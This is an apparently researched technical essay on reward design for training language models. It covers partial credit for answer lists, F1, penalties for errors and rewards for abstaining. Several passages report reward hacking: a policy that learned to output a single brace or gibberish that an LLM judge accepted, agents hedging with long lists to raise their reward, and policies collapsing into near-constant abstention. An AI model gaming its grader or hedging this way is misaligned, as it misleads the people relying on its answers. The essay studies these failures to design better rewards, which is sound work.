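It was worse as a reward. To check the reward during training, the experiment had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The reward closely matched GPT-4o's grades until about the 450th iteration, when the reward rose sharply and the grades did not. The grades later fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted. These answers are less useful than a list, which might contain the right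 one. The reward and the grades also diverged after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and about 200 on the dataset with physics and finance, so the failure was probably not an accident of one run.

The judge had similar weaknesses before fine-tuning, when it accepted 23.6% of the answers made of empty symbols in a separate test with deliberately bad answers. No policy exploited this flaw in training, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the policy being too weak to find it. That fits Gupta and Joshi's point that a policy must produce a trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. It also means that a training run without exploitation is poor evidence that the judge is sound.

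xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, held up much better. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the bad answers in each of the six main kinds of attack, and when it served as part of the reward, its verdicts stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average. None of those six attacks was a list of rival answers, so a judge that rejects gibberish might still accept "1931 or 1932" because one of the two years is right.

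### A discount on "A or B"

A softer approach is to reduce the reward for indecisive wording instead of setting it to zero. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this in two places. The instructions to its judge count hedging as an error when the image supports a definite claim. A separate formula then lowers the total reward R for phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B":

R × exp(−c × max(0, number of such phrases − free allowance))

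The constant c sets how severe the discount is, and the number of phrases allowed without a discount depends on the length of the description. Natural uncertainty about one or two details therefore does not reduce the reward, but each phrase beyond the allowance multiplies it by e⁻ᶜ.

For short answers, the discount would deter listing only if c were large. Suppose a designer added it to a containment check with no free allowance, and the detector counted "1931, 1932 or 1934" as one phrase. The list would earn e⁻ᶜ, compared with 0.5 for "1931", so c would have to exceed 0.69, which halves the reward. With ten equally likely candidates, c would have to exceed 2.3, which removes 90% of the reward for a single "or". The policy could also avoid the discount by writing "1931/1932/1934" if the detector looks only for words.

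Unlike a good single-answer check, the discount can penalize the policy for expressing uncertainty. The SimpleQA grader treats "probably 1931" and "1931" alike, but the discount formula counts "possibly 1931" as one more phrase to discourage. Once the allowance is used up, the policy gets a higher reward for dropping "possibly", however uncertain the answer is. That may be reasonable for describing a clear photograph, but on the bridge question it would reward the policy for sounding certain about a year that has an even chance of being wrong.

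## Credit that shrinks as the list of answers grows

A single-answer check gives "1931 or 1932" a reward of 0 even when one of the years is right. A softer grader counts the candidates and gives a correct list less credit the longer it is. If the grader wrongly counts an extra detail as a second answer, the policy loses only part of its reward. How quickly the credit falls determines whether listing still raises the expected reward.

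### How fast the credit has to fall

Let g(k) be the reward for a list of k mutually exclusive candidates that includes the correct answer, and suppose that a list without the correct answer earns 0. Then

expected reward = g(k) × coverage

A single answer is the best response, whatever the policy believes, exactly when

k × g(k) ≤ g(1) for every k

This condition is sufficient. Let p be the probability of the most likely answer. No candidate has a higher probability than p, so a list of k candidates has coverage of at most k × p and an expected reward of at most k × g(k) × p. Under the condition, that is no more than g(1) × p, the expected reward for giving only the most likely answer.

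The condition is also necessary. Suppose k × g(k) is greater than g(1) for some k, and a question has k equally likely answers. Listing them all earns g(k) for certain, which is more than the average of g(1)/k earned by naming one.

If a correct single answer earns 1, the most generous credit that meets the condition is 1/k for a list of k answers. On the bridge question, naming one year has an expected reward of 0.5, naming two has 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4, and naming all three has 1/3, or about 0.33. When all the candidates are equally likely, the full list and a single guess tie, so a designer who always wants a strict preference for one answer has to give lists slightly less than 1/k.

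A designer could instead deduct a fixed penalty c for every answer after the first. With two equally likely answers, one guess scores 0.5 on average and listing both scores 1 − c, so c must be at least 0.5 to keep the pair from scoring higher. That penalty is enough for every other question too, because only the most likely answer can have a probability above 0.5, so each further answer adds at most 0.5 to the average score. A penalty of 0.1 is too small for the bridge question, where the three responses would score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 on average.

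Partial credit leaves less room for counting errors than a single-answer check does. Under a single-answer check, the full list of years earns more than "1931" on average only if the judge accepts more than half of such lists. Under 1/k credit, if the judge mistakes the full list for one answer with probability e, the list earns e + (1 − e)/3 on average. This exceeds the 0.5 expected from answering "1931" once e is above 0.25. With ten equally likely candidates, any error rate above zero makes the full list earn more than a single answer.

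### Word overlap pays for a second guess

Many search agents train on the F1 score, which also falls as an answer grows. Sun and colleagues switched to it because of overlong answers, and *SAAS* (2026) uses it as a smoother signal than a right-or-wrong verdict. F1 combines token recall with precision, the share of the answer's tokens that appear in the reference, and equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the candidates have equal length and no words in common, a list of k that contains the reference has a precision of 1/k and a recall of 1, so

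F1 = 2 × (1/k) / (1/k + 1) = 2/(k + 1)

This breaks the condition for every k above 1, since k × g(k) is 2k/(k + 1). On the bridge question, listing one, two or three years gives expected rewards of 0.5, 0.53 and 0.5, so the best response is "1931, 1932". Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward whenever it is more than half as likely as the first, because (p₁ + p₂) × 2/3 is then greater than p₁. With ten equally likely candidates, the full list has an expected reward of 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a single guess.

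The definition of F1 in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* strips punctuation but keeps words, so "1931, 1932" has two tokens and "1931 or 1932" has three. With "or", the F1 is 0.5 when one year is right, and the expected reward is 0.4, less than for "1931" alone. F1 therefore discourages listing the years with "or" but rewards listing them with a comma.

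F1 also gives credit for near misses. When *Rethinking the Design* compared F1 with a judging model's verdicts on 1,176 answers, "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 where the correct date was 2 June 1943. A correct year listed beside one wrong year gets the same score. Credit for near misses makes listing less worthwhile when candidates share words. If only those two dates are possible, naming both scores 0.86 and naming only the wrong one scores 0.67, so listing both raises the expected score only when the less likely date is more than three quarters as likely as the other. In the paper's training runs, a cheap judging model worked substantially better as a reward than F1 did.

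Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared F1 with exact match as rewards for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. During the first 250 steps, answers under F1 were about 18% longer on average than under exact match. Second candidates could explain some of this difference, but there cannot have been many. If each list doubled the length of an answer, lists in 18% of responses would account for the whole difference.

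The F1 runs then collapsed in another way. The score dropped sharply because the policy increasingly gave no answer, while the answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward being 0 for both missing and wrong answers.

That explanation seems incomplete. A guess has some chance of a positive F1 and giving no answer has none, so withholding answers was never the best policy. Exact match also gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, but training with it was more stable. The collapse looks more like a failure of the training process than the policy learning to maximize the reward.

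The remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. The table gives average scores, in percent, over seven test sets.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with both penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

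Xu and colleagues then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, and named the resulting agent Search-R1++. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.2% on exact match, compared with 40.3% for their reproduction of Search-R1, the agent they started from.

They did not count lists, but the exact-match scores in the table limit how common lists could have been. An answer with a second candidate fails exact match, yet the policy trained on F1 with penalties matched the reference exactly slightly more often than the policy trained on exact match. So it can't have been adding a second candidate to many answers that were already right. As with Song and colleagues' containment reward, the policy listed candidates much less than the arithmetic favours.

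The penalty for a missing answer also encourages the policy to guess when it can't work out the answer, because a wrong guess earns 0 and a missing answer earns −0.1. The policy could write "I don't know" in the answer field, but that would earn no more than a wrong year.

### The case for paying cautious lists more

Classification researchers studied this kind of credit well before RLVR, and many of them wanted to encourage lists. A set-valued classifier outputs several classes when its prediction is too uncertain to narrow to one. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who receives a short list of possible diseases and has to investigate only those. Examiners who let students mark several options also have to decide how much credit to give a list.

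Credit of 1/k is called discounted accuracy. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011) derived it from a betting game in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*. The house accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for a correct bet. A classifier that cannot choose among k classes can pick one at random, each with probability 1/k. If the true class is on its list, it then wins 1/k on average, whichever class that is. If it picked some classes more often than others, it would average less than 1/k when the true class was the one it picked least often. So 1/k is the highest average win the classifier can guarantee when its list contains the true class, which makes it a fair credit for the list.

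The same paper then argues that this credit can be too low. Suppose one physician always names every possible disease, and another always picks a single disease at random. Discounted accuracy gives them the same score on average, even though the first admits to not knowing and the second gives a confident diagnosis that is worthless.

Zaffalon and colleagues attribute the difference to risk. The first physician earns 0.5 every time, while the second earns 1 or 0, so someone who dislikes variation should value the first physician's answers at more than 0.5. They suggest that a correct list of two classes should earn between 0.6 and 0.8, and they use 0.65 in their experiments, which they note is close to what F1 gives. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) reports results with credit set at 0.65 and 0.80, calling the two measures u65 and u80.

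Two formulas in Mortier and colleagues extend these values to lists of k classes. For two classes, 1.6/k − 0.6/k² gives 0.65 and 2.2/k − 1.2/k² gives 0.80. The table applies both formulas to the bridge question. Its last column shows how likely the second candidate must be, relative to the first, before adding it raises the expected credit.

| Credit for a correct list | One year | Two years | Three years | Second candidate pays above |
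|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment check, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0% of the first |
| u80 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 25% |
| F1, 2/(k + 1) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 50% |
| u65 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 54% |
| Discounted accuracy, 1/k | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 100%, so never |

Mortier and colleagues prove that a single answer is always best if every list of k > 1 answers earns credit below 1/k, which is essentially the sufficient half of the condition above. They call such credit "practically pointless" for set-valued prediction because it never favours a list. A designer who wants to stop answer listing needs credit with that property.

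The argument from risk may apply less to training a language model, because Zaffalon and colleagues limit it to cases where single outcomes matter. A patient cares about one diagnosis, but an online trader who makes many trades a day cares about the total, and luck largely averages out. For one risk-averse utility function, they show that the full list's advantage over random guessing peaks when the number of bets equals the number of classes and then shrinks towards zero. Reinforcement learning averages rewards over many thousands of responses, so its designer is more like the trader. The person who asks when the bridge opened is more like the patient, and might well prefer being given two possible years to being given one picked as if by coin toss. That is a reason to tell the person that the model is unsure, though a list is only one way of doing so.

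The size of the extra credit can also determine which model scores higher. In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a cautious classifier, which could name one class or both, on eight different amounts of data. On the cases where it named both, an ordinary classifier that always chose one was right 59% to 65% of the time. If naming both earns 0.65, the cautious classifier scores at least as well at all eight sizes, but with a credit of 0.6 it would have fallen behind at four of them. Zaffalon and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to establish the decision-maker's preferences carefully. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for eliciting these preferences from users.

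### Questions with several valid answers

The condition on g(k) assumes that at most one candidate is right. Suppose a question asks when a bridge opened, but the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1931 and to cars in 1932, and the question doesn't specify which opening is meant. If the dataset records only one of the years, with equal chances of either, the grader can't distinguish a complete answer from a hedge between two guesses. Giving both years earns 0 under a single-answer check, 0.5 under discounted accuracy and 0.67 under F1, while giving one year earns 0.5 on average under all three. No choice of g(k) can deter the hedge without also deterring the complete answer.

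In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by finding the missing answers before training. Five search agents each answered about 50,000 questions 16 times. When an answer differed from the recorded one, four other models checked whether the evidence in the agent's search supported it. The answer counted as a valid alternative if at least three of the four agreed. Human reviewers accepted 96 of a sample of 100. The procedure found alternatives for 19% of the questions. For example, Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment were both defensible answers to a question about who owns a singer's record label, because the singer had recorded for several labels.

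The training reward uses F1 computed over whole answers instead of words. If the dataset has two valid answers on record, giving both scores 1 and giving one scores 0.67, so a complete answer pays. A response that breaks the format rules earns 0, one with no correct answer earns 0.1, and any other earns

1 − α × (1 − F1)

The constant α sets how much credit an imperfect list loses. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with three values of α and tracked how many answers each policy gave, the most direct test of how a discount affects listing. The table shows expected rewards for the bridge question, calculated from the formula, and its last column shows what happened in training.

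| α | One year | Two years | Three years | Answers given in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 | Rose rapidly |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 | Settled at a moderate number |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | Stayed close to one |

This order matches the arithmetic. Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward if it is more than 8% as likely as the first at α = 0.2, more than 17% at 0.4 and more than 42% at 0.8. No value of α up to 1 would make a single answer best for every set of candidate probabilities, but at 0.8 the policy gave only one answer anyway, perhaps because it seldom had a strong second candidate. Zhang and colleagues also point out that most training questions have only one valid answer. They chose 0.4 because at 0.8 the policy also stopped giving the valid alternatives they wanted.

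At 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter *A²Search* policy averaged an answer-level F1 of 48.4 on four sets of questions that require several steps of research. A 32-billion-parameter agent averaged 46.2 on the same sets. A third policy, which was trained on the same questions as *A²Search* but with only the original references, gave one answer each time and averaged 44.4. On four sets of more general questions, *A²Search* averaged 55.0 and the single-answer policy averaged 52.6.

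These gains do not show that the policy learned to recognise ambiguous questions. Seven of the eight test sets record only one correct answer per question, so a valid alternative gets no credit there and lowers precision. A second guess can still raise the expected score, for the same reason that F1 favours "1931, 1932".

The number of answers also suggests hedging. Zhang and colleagues estimated what share of questions in those seven test sets have valid alternative answers, and the policy gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as those estimates would warrant. On MuSiQue, where it scored lowest, it gave several answers to 47% of questions, although an estimated 20% were ambiguous. It averaged 2.26 answers there, and the published distribution implies that the 6.9% of responses with more than three answers contained about 11 each on average. Under the training reward, a list of 11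 that includes the one recorded answer still earns 0.67.

The policy seems to have listed several answers at least partly because it was unsure, and not only because questions were ambiguous. If ambiguity were the main reason, the policy should have listed more answers on AmbigQA than on MuSiQue. Human annotators recorded an average of 2.1 valid answers per AmbigQA question, but the policy gave only 1.45. This evidence is not conclusive, because the strict checking may have led to low estimates of ambiguity, and AmbigQA was not part of the training data. The AmbigQA score also rose from 44.6 to 48.1, so some of the extra answers there were probably valid alternatives.

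F1 works better when the grader has the complete set of correct items and the policy can work out which items belong in it. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to call chemistry tools, where a question often needs several calls. When the reward was recall alone, the model learned to call everything. With three versions of F1, it averaged 3.06 to 3.16 calls, within 0.1 of the number needed.

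Grading questions with uncertain answers requires knowing how many answers each question has. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) labels each of its 900 research questions as having either a single answer or a set of answers. On a single-answer question such as who won the 1994 World Cup, "Brazil and Italy" fails with no partial credit. On a question with a set of answers, a wrong extra item only lowers F1.

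The label determines which rule applies, but agents can still hedge on questions that call for a list. Gupta and colleagues observed agents adding many low-confidence items to raise their recall. Adding one wrong item to a complete list of ten correct items lowers F1 only from 1 to 0.95, so an agent that has already found most of a long list risks little by guessing at the rest.

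## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for saying "I don't know"

Under a single-answer check, even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". To change this, a designer has to make a wrong answer score lower than an abstention, either by penalising errors or by giving credit for abstention.

### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*, propose a rule with one adjustable number, t. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The penalty is therefore 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

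expected reward = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected reward is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller, so a policy should answer only if its confidence is above t. For "1931", with p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.33 at t = 0.25, zero at t = 0.5 and −1 at t = 0.75. If the policy does answer, it should still give its most probable candidate.

An equivalent rule gives a reward of t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every reward and dividing by 1 − t turns this rule into the first. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so both rules produce identical advantages if the reward has no other parts.

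Examiners have long used penalties to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the scoring rule in the question itself, such as that an error loses 3 points or that abstaining earns 75% credit. They call this an open rubric. A model cannot adjust to a penalty that isn't stated, and how confident it should be before answering depends on the situation. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

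Asking a model to abstain may not be enough. In the 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way developers measure progress. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, only one gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

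The rule reveals little about how sure a model is. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. Averaging over many thresholds would turn the reward into a scoring rule for stated probabilities.

### Stating the penalty to four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) to see whether a scoring rule would favour a simple method for reducing false answers. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

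In the table, each cell gives the average score without this consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
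| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

With no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and the consistency check lowers it for every model. With a penalty of 1, the check raises the score instead, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Even without the check, all four models score higher under the penalty when they are told about it.

In the third column, errors carry no penalty, so abstaining is pointless. The researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from this choice, not from the method that lowered accuracy in the first column.

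Telling the models the penalty did not make them abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

A comparison of two smaller models shows that accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. With no stated scoring rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and became the more accurate of the two, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

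None of this involved training. The SimpleQA grader also rejects responses that offer several answers, so the models could not have gained by listing.

### The penalty does not stop listing

Under a containment check, the chance of being marked right is the coverage of the list, so

expected reward = (coverage − t)/(1 − t)

With the penalty, each added point of coverage is worth 1/(1 − t) times as much as without it, or four times as much at t = 0.75. The table applies this threshold to the bridge question.

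| Response | Containment check | Single-answer check |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0 | 0 |
| 1931 | −1 | −1 |
| 1931 or 1932 | 0.2 | −3 |
| 1931, 1932 or 1934 | 1 | −3 |

The policy is only 50% sure of its best answer, so it should abstain, but under a containment check it earns the most by listing all three years. Raising the penalty does not change this. At t = 0.9, naming two years has an expected reward of −1, but listing all three still earns 1. A higher threshold only means that the list must be longer to beat abstaining.

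GRPO cancels the fourfold increase because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group without abstentions, rewards of 1 and −3 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The penalty therefore does not change the incentive to list several candidate answers, and it has no effect on a policy that never abstains.

Combining the penalty with credit that shrinks as the list grows can also go wrong. Suppose that a list of k answers earns 1/k if it contains the right one and −3 if it does not. This credit never favours a list on its own, but once the penalty is added, the full list of years is better than abstaining because it earns 0.33 for certain. Avoiding the penalty is worth more than the credit lost by listing. The designer has to apply the shrinking credit first and rescale afterwards, so that a correct list of k answers earns (1/k − t)/(1 − t). The full list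 of years then earns −1.67.

Checking that a response gives only one answer removes the incentive to list candidates, and credit for abstaining means the check can fail more often before that incentive returns. Suppose the judge accepts every correct single answer and wrongly accepts a fraction e of the lists that contain the right answer. If abstaining earns t, a list earns e × coverage on average, and it is the best response only if this exceeds both t and p, the expected reward for the best single answer. With ten equally likely candidates and no credit for abstaining, listing all ten is the best response once e is above 10%. At t = 0.75, e must be above 75%, because below that the policy earns more by saying "I don't know".

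The opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers, does more harm than before. If the judge recognises only a fraction r of correct answers, answering earns more reward on average than saying "I don't know" only when r × p is greater than t, so the effective threshold for p rises to t/r. If t = 0.5 and the judge misses half of all correct answers, that threshold is 1, and the policy gains nothing by answering even when its answer is certain to be correct.

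### Training with rewards of +1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1. When the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward if *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2, so an abstention reward of 0 sets the threshold at 0.5.

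The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages that may contain the answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the responses. The table shows results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions, including runs with other abstention rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
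| −1, the same as an error | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the number of wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than 4 points. On a set of difficult questions that almost no version of the model could answer, the resulting policy abstained 84.5% of the time, while the policy trained without credit for abstaining answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

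The table also allows a rough test of the threshold arithmetic. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should remove answers that have between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers lost were correct, which is within the predicted range. The step from 0 to 0.25 also fits, with 17% correct. The step from 0.25 to 0.5 does not fit, because only 13% were correct and the prediction is 25% to 50%. The comparison is between separately trained policies, so the match can only be approximate.

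Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as 0, the same rule as that training reward. If the measure instead counts an abstention as 0.5, the policy trained with that value scores 51.6 and the policy trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward for abstaining depends on how much an error harms the user.

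A policy trained with a rule-based verifier, which misses some correct answers, abstained on 96.4% of the questions and got the other 3.6% wrong. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's coarser signal. The result also fits the effective threshold of t/r, under which saying "I don't know" was the best policy if strict matching rejected at least half of the correct answers.

Wei and colleagues instruct their model judge to reject self-contradictory responses and usually to reject anything that does not match the reference exactly. It would therefore probably reject "1931 or 1932", although the instructions contain no explicit rule against listing several answers. Wei and colleagues do not report whether any policy produced such answers.

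### The same reward on smaller models

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. It used MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
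|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so at a threshold of 0.25 abstaining is never better than answering. As expected, neither model abstained at that threshold (first row).

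Granite's policy in the last row is not the best one. At a reward of 0, about 71% of the answers it still gave were right, which would earn 0.43 on average. That is more than the 0.3 for abstaining, so the policy should have kept answering those questions. However, this estimate is based on only about 21 answers, because the test set had about 100 questions.

On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite had the reverse problem. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, so GRPO had no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it still never abstained, and it answered 66% of the problems correctly.

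Jha and colleagues then taught the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further training with an abstention reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They say this halved the untrained model's errors and lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. The result looks much worse against the first trained policy, which attempted every problem and got 66% right, while the abstaining policy got only 57% right of those it attempted. A model that abstains when it is unsure should be more accurate on the questions it does answer, so this one had probably learned to abstain but not which questions to abstain on.

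### Collapse into constant abstention

Training can lead a model to abstain almost always, even when answering would earn far more. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen search agent with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The agent answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly when abstaining also earned 0, but it abstained on 99.9% of them when abstaining earned 0.05. Continuing to answer would have earned an average of about 0.49 per question, nearly ten times as much.

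*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention always has a positive advantage if its reward is higher than that of a wrong answer. If 14 of 16 responses are wrong and 2 abstain, each abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these numbers are the same whether the reward for abstaining is 0.05 or 1 point higher than the reward for a wrong answer.

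Gao and colleagues found that these groups outnumbered the groups in which abstentions were compared with correct answers. The policy therefore learned to abstain in general before it learned which questions it could answer. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all advantages are zero, so training cannot reverse the collapse. In their experiments with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the policy collapsed quickly when the batch size was 64. With larger batches, accuracy dropped early on, but the collapse was less complete.

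The abstention rate also depends on the starting model. When Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their agent on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, it abstained on 23.9% of questions with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2, and on only 44.1% even with a reward of 0.8. An agent that often finds the answer produces more groups in which abstentions are compared with correct answers.

The remedy in *KARL* uses each group of responses to judge whether the policy can answer the question. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn +1, and abstentions and errors earn −1. If no response is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no correct answer to one of these questions produces no update. The second stage uses the new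 reward on every question.

Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on that dataset.

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| *KARL* | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

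Both stages contributed. Without the first stage, the policy answered 36.0% correctly and abstained on half of the questions. When the first stage used only the ordinary reward, the policy stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

Whether *KARL* improves on the simpler reward of +1, 0 and −1 depends on how heavily errors are penalized. When wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, *KARL* scores 26.0 points on Llama and the simpler reward scores 23.4, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct *KARL* scores 2.1 and the simpler reward 6.8. Gao and colleagues use a measure from earlier work that combines accuracy and errors differently, and *KARL* ranks first on both models by that measure.

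The *KARL* reward also does not make answering the best policy. A policy that always abstains never produces a correct response, so the reward treats every question as beyond its ability and gives it the maximum reward of +1 each time. Gao and colleagues use the first stage of training to avoid this outcome. Someone who reused the reward without that stage, or on a model that already abstained often, could not rely on this protection.

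### Setting the reward by the difficulty of the question

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, AWA-RL, estimates in advance how likely the agent is to answer each question correctly. An earlier version of the agent, which never abstains, attempts every training question, and its success rate p sets the reward for abstaining:

abstention reward = 1 − p^γ

The constant γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for abstaining. A second adjustment lowers this reward when the agent abstains on more of a batch than these estimates imply, and raises it when the agent abstains on less. This encourages the agent to resume answering before abstention dominates.

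The reward for a correct answer is 1, so the expected reward for answering is p. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ. At Zhang and colleagues' preferred setting of γ = 0.2, answering has the higher expected reward when the success rate is above about 24%, before the batch adjustment. Zhang and colleagues use p^γ in place of p in this comparison, which would put the threshold at about 3%. On the bridge question, the expected reward is 0.5 for answering "1931" and 0.13 for abstaining.

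The threshold also varies between questions in a way that doesn't suit a search agent. If earlier attempts at a question succeeded 90% of the time, abstaining earns only 0.02, so an agent whose search fails should still guess unless it is less than 2% sure of its answer. On a question with a 10% success rate, the threshold is 37%. The reward therefore discourages abstention most on usually easy questions, even when the agent has found no evidence this time.

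In training, the method prevented the collapse. Without the initial fine-tuning, the agent abstained on 24.6% of questions at γ = 0.2 and answered 45.9% correctly. With fine-tuning, it abstained on 19.2% and answered 52.9% correctly, and 66.2% of the answers it gave were right. With a fixed reward of 0.2, a similar share of the answers it gave were right (64.9%), but it answered only 48.8% of the questions correctly.

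That advantage again depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, the fine-tuned agent scores about 0.25 at γ = 0.2 and 0.30 at γ = 1, while a fixed reward of 0.6 also gives about 0.30. The adaptive reward is most clearly useful when the agent starts without fine-tuning.

AWA-RL's judge accepts an answer that means the same as at least one reference answer, but its instructions do not cover responses with several candidates. If the judge accepted "1931, 1932 or 1934", the reward would be 1, twice the expected reward for "1931". Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the agent gave lists.

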